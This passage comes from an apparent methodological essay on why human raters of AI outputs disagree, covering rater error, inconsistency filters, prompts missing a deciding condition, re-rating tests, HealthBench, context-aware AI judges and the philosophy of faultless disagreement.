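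Their model estimates a separate true label for each group. In a simulation, its estimates of how often each rater answered in earnest correlated at 0.81 with the true rates, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a popular relative of Dawid–Skene. The simulation suits their model because both assume one true opinion per group. The model also needs each rater's group as an input. That may be practical when opinions follow age or politics, but when raters split because some were thinking of kidney disease, a team rarely knows which ones.

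### Asking raters to reconsider

A more direct way to find errors is to show raters their old answers and ask whether they still agree with them. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this for natural language inference, a task in which annotators decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first ("entailment"), conflicts with it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). Four trained annotators labelled 500 pairs from a collection already known for disagreement. They could choose several labels per pair and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if no annotator who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation for it.

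In one pair, the first sentence says that a price might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says it can be as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" because the text said cents, not dollars. Two chose "neutral" because the text gives only a lower limit. On review, the annotator who chose "contradiction" withdrew it, although two of the other three thought the explanation made sense. The label was therefore an error by that annotator's own standard, even though it would have passed a majority vote of the other three.

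The annotators stood by 89% of their explanations and withdrew the rest. The 500 pairs had originally received 878 different labels, counting each label once per pair, and 129 of those (15%) turned out to be errors. Removing the withdrawn explanations raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Removing explanations that most of the other annotators rejected gave 0.69, but that filter deletes unpopular answers, so the 0.50 is more informative. Errors had caused a good deal of the disagreement, but much of it remained after the annotators withdrew their errors, with an average of 1.5 labels per pair.

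Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether unpopular labels tend to be errors. An earlier project had collected 100 crowd workers' answers to the same pairs. Of the 100 labels with the least support from those workers, only 35 were errors. Counting votes among the four trained annotators found 42 errors in the 100 most suspicious labels, and counting how often the other annotators had approved the explanations found 47. GPT-4, the best model in this 2024 test, found 46. All these methods did much better than chance, which would have found about 15. Even so, somebody still believed in most of the labels at the top of every list, so a team that deleted them automatically would remove fewer errors than considered views.

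### Shared truth or personal standard

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same data to ask how the apparent sources of error depend on how error is defined. Their framework separates item difficulty, the rater's consistent tendencies, the rater's own interpretation of the item, and temporary circumstances such as fatigue. The last three correspond roughly to level, pattern and occasion noise.

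In one statistical model, an error was a label that differed from a shared truth, defined as the label whose explanations had won the most approval. In the other, an error was a label whose author later rejected their own explanation for it. The table gives the standard deviation of each source's effect on the log-odds of an error, so a larger number means the source matters more.

| Source of variation | Error against a shared truth | Error against the rater's own standard |
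|---|---|---|
| Differences between items | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Differences between raters | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| Differences between two ways of scoring the same label | 0.22 | not estimated |

Errors depended mostly on the item when measured against a shared truth, but almost entirely on the rater when measured against personal standards. Chew and colleagues conclude that personal standards fit this dataset better, and that improving the items alone would not remove the disagreement.

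The contrast is striking, but there were only four raters, and differences in their strictness could explain much of it. In the model, an average rater would reject about 7% of their own explanations, a rater one standard deviation above average would reject 21%, and a rater one standard deviation below would reject 2%. This spread could mean that some raters had labelled carelessly, or that some were severe when reviewing their own work. Another model in the same paper, of who approved whose explanations, supports the second reading. The raters differed greatly in how readily they approved explanations (a standard deviation of 1.08) but hardly at all in how often their own explanations were approved (0.13). A rater who withdraws many labels may therefore be strict with everyone. Because level noise affects the review as well as the original ratings, a team should correct for strictness before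 ranking its raters by how often they change their minds.

Ambiguity also seemed to have opposite effects on the two measures. On ambiguous items, the odds of departing from the shared truth were about nine times as high, while the odds of a rater rejecting their own explanation were about a third lower. Much of this follows from the definitions. An item counted as ambiguous if annotators had accepted explanations for more than one label, so at least one accepted label had to differ from the shared truth. This definition also selects items on which people had approved more of the explanations.

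The model doesn't measure occasion noise directly either, because nobody labelled the same pair twice. The 0.22 in the table comes from scoring a single label by two different rules.

### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that dropping raters who contradict themselves can change the results a great deal. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. They report in their abstract that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

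The researchers had language models sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance they would expect from the same number of that rater's scores picked at random. Inconsistency here means a high ratio, not two different ratings of the same prompt.

This measure can penalise good judgment. The self-harm theme might include one question about how to support a friend and another asking for methods. A rater who scores them 5 and 95 has a large variance within the theme, while a rater who gives both 95 has none. Severe raters may also get low ratios because scores near the top of the scale have little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters with higher ratios gave lower harm ratings on average (a correlation of −0.65) and concluded that inconsistent raters are more permissive.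 Their measure may have produced part of that correlation.

To test the effect of filtering, the researchers simulated many panels of five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Panels from the more consistent half of the raters gave a different label from panels drawn from all raters on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. These counts do not confirm the 18.6%, which would be 17 out of about 91 prompts, or both counts together out of about 150. If the percentage combines the two counts, it includes prompts whose label changed when the researchers kept only the less consistent raters, the reverse of the filter they describe.

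The filter also discarded half the raters. Discarding a random half would flip the majority label on some close prompts too, and the simulation didn't include that comparison. The 13-point figure is the gap between the average ratings of the two halves (13.19 points). If each half supplied the same number of ratings, dropping one would move the overall mean by half the gap, or about 6.6 points. The study does show that the choice of raters can change majority labels, but its headline numbers are a poor guide to how much a team would gain or lose by removing raters who contradict themselves.

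### Raters who are rightly unsure

Filtering out inconsistent raters can remove people who contradict themselves because they are unsure, and on a hard item their uncertainty may be justified. Suppose a rater is certain about 80 of 100 yes/no items and torn on the other 20. If they have to choose and pick at random on those 20 each time, they will match their earlier answers on about 90 items. A rater who answers yes to everything without reading will match on all 100, so a filter based on consistency alone would rank that rater higher.

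Real repeat ratings from PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, allow a partial test. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone gave the same reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart, and sorted them by the likely reason. Because they looked only for large differences, the cases provide examples of inconsistency but don't show how common it is.

In 25 of the 44 cases, the researchers saw no plausible reason for the rater's preference to change. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching, an outdoor treasure hunt, 89 and 15. Honest doubt is an unlikely explanation for those scores. In another 14 cases, the reply could reasonably be judged in more than one way. One person scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West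 is a good role model 87 and then 54, and may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers inferred these reasons from the content and didn't ask the raters, so the proportions are tentative. Still, around a third of the cases look like the kind of uncertainty the objection is meant to protect.

*Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (Yung, Ignatev and colleagues, 2026) describes similar behaviour in a harder task. Raters had to say how two passages of text were related, for example as cause or contrast, without a linking word to make it plain. Two of the raters often defaulted to "no relation" when a passage was difficult. The researchers also examined 300 labels from three other raters. About 35% matched another rater's label. The researchers attributed 31% to disagreement over ambiguous text and classed 11% as errors because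 they could find no justification for them. Errors therefore made up roughly one in six of the labels that didn't match.

Inconsistency also seems to depend more on the topic than on the rater. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues modelled their inconsistency ratio and found that, after accounting for raters' traits, differences between themes explained about half of the remaining variance and differences between raters about 11%. The ratio is an imperfect measure, but this result gives little support for removing raters.

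The objection is therefore a good reason not to drop everyone whose answers change, but it doesn't justify keeping someone who scores a routine greeting at both ends of the scale. A fairer test would repeat items on which any attentive person should give the same answer, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest using such items to set the threshold for inconsistency. A rater who fails on those is probably not paying attention. When careful raters change their answers on other items, the maintainer can learn something about those items.

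An "unsure" option would let raters report their doubt, so the team wouldn't have to infer it from contradictory answers. Yung and colleagues caution that paid crowd workers may misuse an option to skip difficult items. A team can check for this by looking at which items a rater marks "unsure", because someone who also marks the easy ones is probably saving effort.

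## Questions that leave out a deciding condition

Careful and consistent raters can still disagree if an item leaves out a fact that decides its rating (an unstated condition). For the ibuprofen answer, the unstated condition is the user's health, but it can be many other kinds of fact.

| Request and reply | Unstated condition | The reply is good if | The reply is bad if |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can I record a phone call without telling the other person?" "Yes." | Jurisdiction | both people are in New York | both people are in California |
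| "Is the UK in the European Union?" "Yes." | Date | the user asked in 2019 | the user asked in 2021 |
| "Is coffee good for you?" "Yes, in moderation." | The user's health | the user is healthy | the user has a condition that coffee makes worse |
| "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?" A page about ribosomes and cell walls | The reader's expertise | the reader studies pharmacology | the reader is ten years old |
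| "Write an email that gets staff to click a link." A convincing fake | The purpose of the request | a security team is testing its own staff | the sender wants to steal passwords |

The questions about coffee and antibiotics come from *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a study of what happens when raters learn more about the person asking.

A missing fact is an unstated condition only if it would change the rating, and that depends on the criterion. For example, raters can judge whether a reply is polite without knowing about the user's kidney function. The same prompt and reply can therefore be a complete item under one criterion and incomplete under another.

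Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. A value judgment is "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" otherwise. They think raters make non-basic judgments, which some further fact could reverse, in many, perhaps most, comparisons of AI answers.

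The number of items with this problem is hard to estimate. Malaviya and colleagues sampled 3,580 queries from five datasets for testing chatbots and had three language models judge whether each query needed more context. All three classified 1,881 queries (53%) as needing it. But that context included preferences about length, format and tone, along with facts such as age and location. Many of those details would make an answer slightly better or worse without reversing anyone's judgment, so 53% is probably well above the share of queries that leave out a deciding condition.

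### How raters fill the gap

A rater who is forced to choose has to assume something about the missing fact, often without noticing. Someone who takes ibuprofen every month may picture a person like themselves, while a kidney nurse may picture one of their patients. Each then gives a sensible rating to a different question, but the dataset stores both as ratings of the same item.

Yung and colleagues found this among people who labelled how two passages of text were related. One excerpt from a novel didn't make clear how the characters knew each other or what was happening to them, so the raters' labels depended on the wider story each had assumed.

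Disagreement of this kind should shrink when raters get the missing fact. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) surveys research on labelling abusive comments. It calls disagreement reducible if more information would lower it, and irreducible if it would not. Disagreement about how rude a comment must be to count as abuse would be irreducible.

### How much of the variance comes from the assumption

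If the maintainer knew what each rater had assumed, they could split an item's variance into two parts. Let R be the rating and C the condition that the rater assumed. The law of total variance says:

Var(R) = E[Var(R|C)] + Var(E[R|C])

E[Var(R|C)] is the average variance among raters who assumed the same condition. Var(E[R|C]) is the variance of the groups' mean ratings, which measures how much the ratings differed because raters assumed different conditions.

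In the ibuprofen example, the five raters who pictured a healthy adult gave four 5s and a 4, with a mean of 4.8 and a variance of 0.16. The other five gave four 1s and a 2, with a mean of 1.2 and the same variance. Each group's mean is 1.8 points from the overall mean of 3, so the variance between the groups is 1.8², or 3.24. Adding the 0.16 within the groups gives the total variance of 3.40, about 95% of which comes from the raters' differing assumptions.

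That percentage depends on both how much the condition matters and how many raters make each assumption. With two possible assumptions, the between-group variance is p(1 − p)d², where p is the share of raters who make one of the assumptions and d is the gap between the groups' means. Here d is 3.6 points. If only one rater in ten pictured a patient with kidney disease, the between-group variance would fall from 3.24 to 1.17. If nobody did, it would be zero and the item's total variance would be 0.16, although the answer would be no safer for someone with kidney disease.

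Agreement among raters is poor evidence that an item states every condition needed to answer it. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022), which examined how people judge whether one sentence follows from another, found that annotators may converge on one interpretation of an item that allows several. Checking only split items for unstated conditions will miss those where every rater made the same assumption. These may do more harm, because the gold label looks reliable but is wrong for some users.

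It's worth asking raters what they assumed, because their answers suggest which condition to investigate, but the answers can't establish what caused the difference in ratings. A severe rater may score most medical advice low and, when asked, come up with a sick patient to justify it. Splitting the variance by assumption would then make a difference caused by the rater's severity look like an effect of the imagined patient. Very detailed answers cause another problem. If ten raters describe ten different patients, every group has one member, so the variance within groups is zero and the assumption seems to explain all the variance.

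### The re-rating test

The maintainer can avoid these problems by choosing the condition for the raters. If different assumptions caused the split, then raters who all receive the same condition should mostly agree. This gives a test:

1. Write one version of the item for each value of the condition, for example "The user is a healthy adult" and "The user has chronic kidney disease". Leave the prompt, the AI output and the criterion as they were.
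2. Recruit new raters and assign them to the versions at random. Give the original item to another random group.
3. Compare the variance within each version with the variance in the group that saw the original, and compare the versions' mean ratings.

If the diagnosis is right, ratings of the ibuprofen answer should have a variance of about 3.4 for the original question and about 0.16 for each of the two versions, and the two versions should have mean ratings of about 4.8 and 1.2.

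The group that sees the original matters because new ratings of a split item tend to be less split even when the item is unchanged. Without this group, we would attribute that drop to the added sentence. Random assignment matters because it spreads severe raters across the versions.

Several results would count against the diagnosis:

- The ratings within each version are as spread out as those of the original. The raters then disagree about something else, such as what the criterion means, or the maintainer has stated the wrong condition.
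- The ratings come together, but both versions have the same mean. The condition doesn't change the rating, so different assumptions about it can't have caused the split. Perhaps the extra sentence made people read more carefully.
- The ratings of the original come together too. The first panel was probably unlucky or careless.

Raters might also agree about the kidney patient but split over the healthy adult, because some imagine a single tablet and others daily use. Kidney health then explains only part of the original split, and the question about the healthy adult needs another condition, such as the dose.

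The test doesn't need many raters. If the condition is irrelevant and people are evenly divided over every version, the chance that five raters all approve of the answer for the healthy adult is 1 in 32. The chance that five others all reject it for the kidney patient is the same, so both would happen by luck about once in 1,000 items. With three raters per version, both would happen about once in 64 items, and a team that tested 1,000 such items would wrongly conclude that the condition matters for about 16 of them.

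The wording of the condition needs more care than the number of raters. "The user has chronic kidney disease" states a fact, whereas "the user has a disease that makes ibuprofen dangerous" leads raters to the answer. Pitis and colleagues describe the extreme case, a context that just names the preferred response. Such a context would make raters agree on any item, including one where their disagreement is really about values.

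### Missing information in HealthBench

No team has published the full test on a large set of medical items, but HealthBench's existing ratings allow a related comparison. Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the sources of disagreement in 60,896 judgments of 29,511 items by 186 physicians. Consistent differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variance in the met/not-met labels, and differences between the 34 criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was unexplained.

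They interpret that remainder as pattern noise and occasion noise. This overstates the noise, because their model has no term for the individual reply, and some replies meet a criterion that others fail. Two physicians judging the same item disagreed about 22% of the time. For yes/no labels, the variance between raters of the same item is half that rate, or about 0.11, compared with a total variance of 0.18. So around 60% of the total variance is disagreement between raters, which still has to be explained.

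Most of the obvious explanations accounted for little or none of the disagreement among physicians. The choice of criterion accounted for only 3.6–6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed. Removing the votes of seven unusually lenient or severe physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties differed significantly, and a model that received the full text of each item predicted disagreement no better than chance.

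Missing information better accounted for the disagreement between raters. In a separate exercise, physicians had agreed on a tag for the kind of uncertainty in each of 711 prompts. These prompts supplied 8,526 of the items.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Items | Share on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Only medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
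| Neither | 2,730 | 13.2% |

The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high for prompts with missing information or ambiguous wording as for prompts with no uncertainty (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). For prompts with only medical uncertainty, the ratio was 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25). Another set of tags, covering 3,230 items, recorded whether the prompt gave enough context. Physicians disagreed on 35.3% of the items without enough context and 25.8% of the others.

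Physicians disagreed no more often about questions that medicine can't answer. Such questions can still have a clear correct reply. If trials of a supplement have given mixed results, two physicians who know the trials will both approve of a reply that says so, without having to guess the supplement's true effect. But when the prompt leaves out the patient's age or kidney function, two physicians may assume different values.

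Borgohain and Mariathas report that the uncertainty tags explain only 3.4% of the variance in disagreement, which is compatible with a doubling of the odds. Physicians agreed on 72% of the items with missing information and disagreed on 13% of the items without any uncertainty, so the tag is a poor guide to any single item. Adding the missing information could still reduce the total considerably. The three rates imply about 1,640 disagreements, and if completing the prompts lowered the disagreement rate on those items from 28.0% to 13.2%, about 500 of them, nearly a third, would disappear.

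That estimate assumes that the missing information caused the whole difference. The data can't show this, because nobody added the information and collected new ratings. The tag combines missing facts with ambiguous wording, and it applies to the whole prompt, although a fact that decides one criterion may be irrelevant to another. Prompts with missing information may also have had criteria that are harder to apply, such as whether a reply asks for the right details. The comparison doesn't adjust for the criterion, which explains at least as much of the variance in disagreement as the tags do.

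The sample is also narrow. The three rates average 19.2%, the same rate Borgohain and Mariathas give for HealthBench's "hedging" conversations, so the comparison probably covers only that group, one of seven in HealthBench. Also, 94.1% of all items had only two graders, so the ratings aren't enough to tell whether physicians form two camps, as the diagnosis predicts, or one of the two graders made a mistake.

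### Giving people the missing context

Experiments can show whether added context actually brings raters together, and the results so far are weaker than the ibuprofen example would suggest.

Malaviya and colleagues gave people 100 underspecified queries, each with answers from three pairs of models. Some raters saw only the query and the two answers. Others also saw an invented context, written as follow-up questions with replies, such as "Do you have hypertension?" "Yes." In a third condition, the models received the context as well, so their answers changed. Three people judged each comparison in each condition, giving 2,700 ratings. The table gives the average share of raters who chose the most common judgment.

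| Models compared | No context | Context for raters | Context for raters and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

Agreement rose in all six comparisons, by 3 to 9 points, but only the largest rise was statistically significant. Agreement was also low throughout. Three people choosing between two answers by coin toss would average 75% on this measure. These raters could also declare a tie, which lowers the figure expected by chance, but they were clearly far from consensus even with the context.

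The effect may be stronger than the experiment showed. The contexts contained about nine details on average, and most queries probably had no single detail that decided which answer was better. Each query also came with only one context, so the experiment couldn't show whether opposite contexts would push raters in opposite directions. But part of the rise may not have come from the context at all. Raters who saw it first had to check both answers against every detail, and a checklist can make people more consistent whatever it contains.

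Context changed which model won, mainly by changing the answers. Without it, raters preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. When only the raters had the context, Gemini still led by 51% to 41%, and the leaders in the other two pairs also stayed the same. When the models had the context too, GPT-4o led Gemini by 53% to 33%.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, separated raters' uncertainty from disagreement between raters, which an ordinary rating mixes together. Their raters marked a range of acceptable scores instead of a single score. A wide range means that the rater is unsure, while narrow ranges in different places mean that confident raters disagree. People rated 50 pairs of words for similarity and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussions for toxicity. About five people rated each item without context. Five others saw an example sentence for each word, or the comment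 that the Wikipedia comment was replying to.

For the 10% of items with the widest ranges, context narrowed the ranges by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. Because these items were picked for their wide ranges, some narrowing was likely anyway. But a third group of raters, who received extra guidelines instead of context, showed no significant narrowing on the same items, so the context probably did help.

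When raters were given context, disagreement between them rose slightly across all the items, by 2.1% for word pairs and 3.5% for comments, although neither rise met the researchers' threshold for significance. This fits poorly with the idea that raters split because they silently assume different things. If they did, each rater should give a narrow range in a different place, and context should bring the ranges closer together. Instead, the context mainly helped people who already knew they were unsure.

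The result is weaker evidence against the re-rating test than it seems, because the researchers used whatever context was available and didn't check whether it decided the rating. If a word had several meanings, they illustrated one at random. A parent comment may show that an insult was a joke, or it may give raters something new to disagree about. Chen and Zhang suggest that context exposed differences over what counts as toxic. Adding background to every item therefore won't reliably remove the splits. The re-rating test only predicts the effect of adding a fact that the maintainer has named in advance and expects to reverse the rating.

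### Conditions that reverse a preference

Pitis and colleagues built a dataset around such reversals. They had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in pairs. Both examples in a pair have the same request and the same two answers, but their contexts differ, and the preferred answer changes with the context. In one pair, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The answer that concentrates on nutrition and history is better for a nutrition class, and the one that concentrates on the restaurant business is better for a business competition.

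People who saw the context agreed with the intended preference on 97 of 100 examples where the context was a short criterion and 95 of 100 where it was a situation. These rates are much higher than in the other experiments, as one would expect when the context decides the answer. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples to be easy to judge once the context was known, and the researchers didn't ask people to judge them without it. The check shows that stating a condition can settle a comparison, but not how many real splits it would settle.

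The paper also gives a limit on the error that an unstated condition can cause. Let d(z) be the true advantage of one answer over another for users in condition z, and d̂(z) the raters' estimate of it. Let p(z) be the share of users in that condition, and q(z) the share that the raters assume. Then

|Σ p(z)d(z) − Σ q(z)d̂(z)| ≤ Σ p(z)|d(z) − d̂(z)| + Σ |d̂(z)| |p(z) − q(z)|

The left side is the error in the overall preference. The first sum on the right is the error in judging the answers for a known condition, and the second is the error in estimating how common each condition is.

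The second sum can be large even if the raters judge every condition perfectly. Suppose a plain "yes" to the ibuprofen question beats a cautious reply by 2 points for healthy users and loses by 4 points for kidney patients. If 95% of users are healthy, "yes" is better on average by 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 4 = 1.7 points. If half the raters picture a kidney patient, their ratings favour the cautious reply by 1 point. The error is 2.7 points, all of it from the second sum. More raters like these would give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. (A team might still prefer the cautious reply because one serious injury outweighs many small conveniences, but that is a decision about harm, and it shouldn't depend on which patients the raters happened to imagine.)

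### AI judges that know the user

The experiments of 2025 and 2026 mostly replace human raters with an AI judge, which can score the same answer for many users at little cost. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 48 common questions about health and money. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. OpenAI's o3 then scored each answer's safety from 1 to 7, with and without a profile.

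Without a user profile, the answers averaged about 5 ("safe"). The same answers averaged about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users and scored between 5 and 6 for users with low vulnerability. When the judge had no profile, it therefore scored the answers roughly as if the user had few problems.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models up to five facts about the user in the prompt. Scores for the most vulnerable users rose to almost 4, but a judge with the full profile still scored the answers about a point lower than a judge without it. A prompt can apparently include the details people say they would mention and still omit something that matters.

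Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, applied a similar method to real users. They identified 15,555 health conversations in the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored the replies on their own, then again with a profile drawn from the same person's earlier conversations. Without the profiles, it rated between 20.6% and 26.3% of conversations as high-risk, depending on the country. Adding the profiles raised that share by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about one in four conversations first rated safe were then rated unsafe for that user. Fitness advice moved from among the safest topics to among the riskiest once the scoring accounted for users' medical conditions.

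Both studies show that a fact about the user can change a rating substantially, but neither shows that human raters split because they assume different facts. Each study used a single judge, so it measured variance between conditions, not between raters. A judge that has just read a list of someone's illnesses may also rate danger higher than a physician would. Kempermann and colleagues did not check their judge's scores against experts. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella checked the high-risk ratings in a sample of 400 conversations, and one of them identified a specific fault in all 128. However, the paper does not describe that reader as a clinician, and the check could not find risks that the judge had missed.

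A team that runs the re-rating test with an AI judge also needs to confirm that the judge uses the condition. Pitis and colleagues told several models from 2023 and 2024 that the response should be nonsense and the rating random. On one benchmark, Prometheus-2 still matched the dataset's original preferences 88% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random ratings. Newer models follow instructions better, but a team can easily repeat the check with a few items whose correct rating is known to reverse under the condition.

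When the rated conversations are real, the maintainer may be able to find the missing condition instead of inventing it. The profiles in the ChatGPT study came entirely from what users had already revealed, sometimes many conversations earlier. If a dataset shows raters only the last question and reply, its maintainer can, with the user's consent, look through the rest of the history for the missing fact and learn which version of the question the user was asking.

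## Vague criteria and conflicting standards

Suppose the user in the ibuprofen example says they are a healthy adult, and the assistant replies, "Yes, take two tablets." The raters now have the fact they were missing, but they may still split over whether the reply is "safe". Some may call it safe because two tablets won't hurt a healthy adult, while others may call it unsafe because it doesn't give a daily maximum.

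Both groups may be guessing what the team meant by "safe". If so, the criterion is vague about where to draw the line, and the team can fix it with a sharper definition, such as "a healthy adult who follows the reply exactly will come to no harm". Raters who marked the reply down will then accept the definition and change their ratings.

But some of these raters may believe that nobody should recommend a medicine without stating its limit. They can still apply the new definition, but they will say it leaves out part of what makes advice safe. Their standard conflicts with the other raters' standard, and a definition can settle the conflict only by adopting one of the two.

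A new definition will raise agreement whether the criterion was vague or the raters held conflicting standards, as long as they follow it, so a rise doesn't show that the original problem was vagueness. The maintainer can learn more by asking the raters who changed their answers whether the new definition describes what they had been trying to judge. Having raters write down their own definition before they see the team's also helps, because a rater who hesitates probably had no firm standard.

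If a criterion is only vague, the team can choose any sensible cutoff, as long as every rater uses it. If raters hold conflicting standards, a model's score measures how well it meets the standard the team chose, and a team with other values might rank the same models differently.

### A meeting to clarify a criterion

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports agreement before and after such a clarification. The study uses tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles a simulated customer's requests to an airline or a shop under a written company policy. Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of these conversations, answering three questions about each. When asked whether the agent had complied with the policy, they gave the same answer for 65.0% of the conversations, although both had the policy and the full transcript.

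The raters had planned to hold one meeting if agreement was low. At the meeting, they decided to judge only how things stood at the end of the conversation, so an agent that broke a rule and then corrected its mistake would count as compliant. Each rater then judged all 120 conversations again, and agreement rose from 78 conversations to 89, or 74.2%.

| Measure | Before the meeting | After the meeting |
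|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.650 | 0.742 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.317 | 0.306 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.315 | 0.595 |

Gwet's AC1 corrects for chance as kappa does, but it estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" answers. That estimate shrinks when most answers are the same, while kappa's grows. Under the new rule both annotators answered "compliant" more often, so kappa's estimate rose from about 49% to 63% and AC1's fell from 49% to 36%. Readers who see only one of the two statistics will therefore conclude that the meeting achieved nothing, if it is kappa, or that it was a great success, if it is AC1.

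The published coefficients imply that after the meeting the annotators agreed on 13 violations and disagreed on another 31 conversations. Before the meeting, they had agreed on at least 30 violations. All of the added agreement came from conversations that both annotators now passed. Im writes that the labels converged once the criterion was narrowed to outcomes, but this is generous because the annotators became no better at finding the same violations.

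At the meeting, the annotators settled one open point, whether a corrected mistake counts as a violation. But the figures don't show whether that point had been vague or contested. Someone might hold that an agent breaks the policy as soon as it reveals a booking to an unverified caller, even if it then corrects the mistake. If one annotator gave up this kind of view for the sake of a common rule, agreement would have risen just as it would if neither had ever thought about corrected mistakes. Nobody judged the conversations again under the old rule, so some of the rise may also have come from reading them a second time. The study had only two annotators, both from the same company and one of them the study's author, so the result is a weak basis for predicting what a meeting would do for other teams.

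The remaining disagreements may often have arisen because one annotator overlooked something that the other could point to. In a final meeting, the annotators went through these disagreements one by one and wrote down a reason for each decision. The finished labels contain 37 violations, so if the 13 agreed violations stayed, about 24 of the 31 disputed conversations were ultimately labeled as violations. Oversights would explain this result, although one annotator may simply have been more persuasive.

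Im had collected the labels to test four automated ways of scoring agents. On policy compliance, these methods matched the final labels between 59.5% and 67.2% of the time, after weighting to represent all 2,160 conversations in the study. A program that always answered "compliant" would have matched 68.8%. Because people disagreed so much about this criterion, it is hard to say how much of the failure is due to the automated methods.

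### Can both sides be right?

When a conflict of standards remains, the maintainer may wonder whether one side has to be wrong. Philosophers discuss this question under the name "faultless disagreement". In *Faultless Disagreement*, a paper read to the Aristotelian Society in 2003, Kölbel defines it as a situation in which one person believes a proposition p, another believes not-p, and neither has made a mistake. In one of the examples, two art lovers, Olivia and Felicity, both know the work of Matisse and Picasso well, but Olivia thinks Matisse is better and Felicity thinks Picasso is.

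Most people, Kölbel thinks, find it natural to say that neither woman is mistaken. Yet a short argument seems to rule this out:

1. Olivia believes p, and Felicity believes not-p.
2. It is true that p if and only if p.
3. It is a mistake to believe a proposition that is not true.
4. Suppose p. Then not-p is not true (by 2), so Felicity has made a mistake (by 3).
5. Suppose instead not-p. Then p is not true, so Olivia has made a mistake.
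6. Either way, one of them has made a mistake.

The argument also applies outside painting. If p is "this reply is safe" and two raters disagree about p, the same steps show that one of them is wrong.

One way out is to deny premise 1. On this view, Olivia believes only that she prefers Matisse and Felicity that she prefers Picasso, so they don't contradict each other. Kölbel objects that believing Matisse is better is different from believing that you prefer him. Someone who admired Matisse on Monday and changed their mind by Wednesday can say, "I was wrong that Matisse is better, but I was right that I preferred Matisse." They couldn't say this if the two beliefs had the same content.

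The objection is convincing for beliefs about art, but some rating forms ask raters only about preference. Two raters who give opposite answers to "Which reply do you prefer?" may both be reporting their preferences correctly. If the form asks which reply is more accurate, their answers contradict each other. A team that asks about preference and then uses the majority answer as ground truth is mistakenly treating what most of its raters prefer as a property of the replies.

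A realist accepts the conclusion and says that one party is wrong, even if nobody can ever find out which. Kölbel objects that realists can't explain why people treat some disagreements so differently from others. If two people get different counts of the people in a room, they assume that one of them has miscounted and check, but they don't do this when they disagree about whether sardines are tasty.

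On a milder realist view, one party believes something false but neither has reasoned badly. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, and Davis, in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, defend versions of this view. Kölbel is puzzled that flawless reasoning could lead to a false belief and suggests that a truly careful thinker would have withheld judgment. But a rater facing a forced choice has to answer, so a careful rater may well give a false answer when the evidence is thin.

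Kölbel instead revises premise 3, so that it is a mistake to believe a proposition that is not true from one's own perspective. If p is true from Olivia's perspective and false from Felicity's, neither is mistaken. On matters such as the number of chairs in a room, the rules for forming beliefs require everyone to agree, so when two people disagree, one must still be wrong. But Wright, who once tried to rescue faultless disagreement by revising classical logic, reports that most theorists now reject the idea as incoherent.

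The realist's reply deserves more weight for AI ratings than for sardines, because safety standards rest partly on predictions. Some raters want a chatbot to remind distressed users that it isn't a professional, while others think the reminder drives people away. A trial could show how often it does, and one side might then have to concede. Until someone runs that trial, the realist can tell the maintainer only that a correct rating exists, which doesn't help the maintainer choose the gold label.

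### Three psychiatrists

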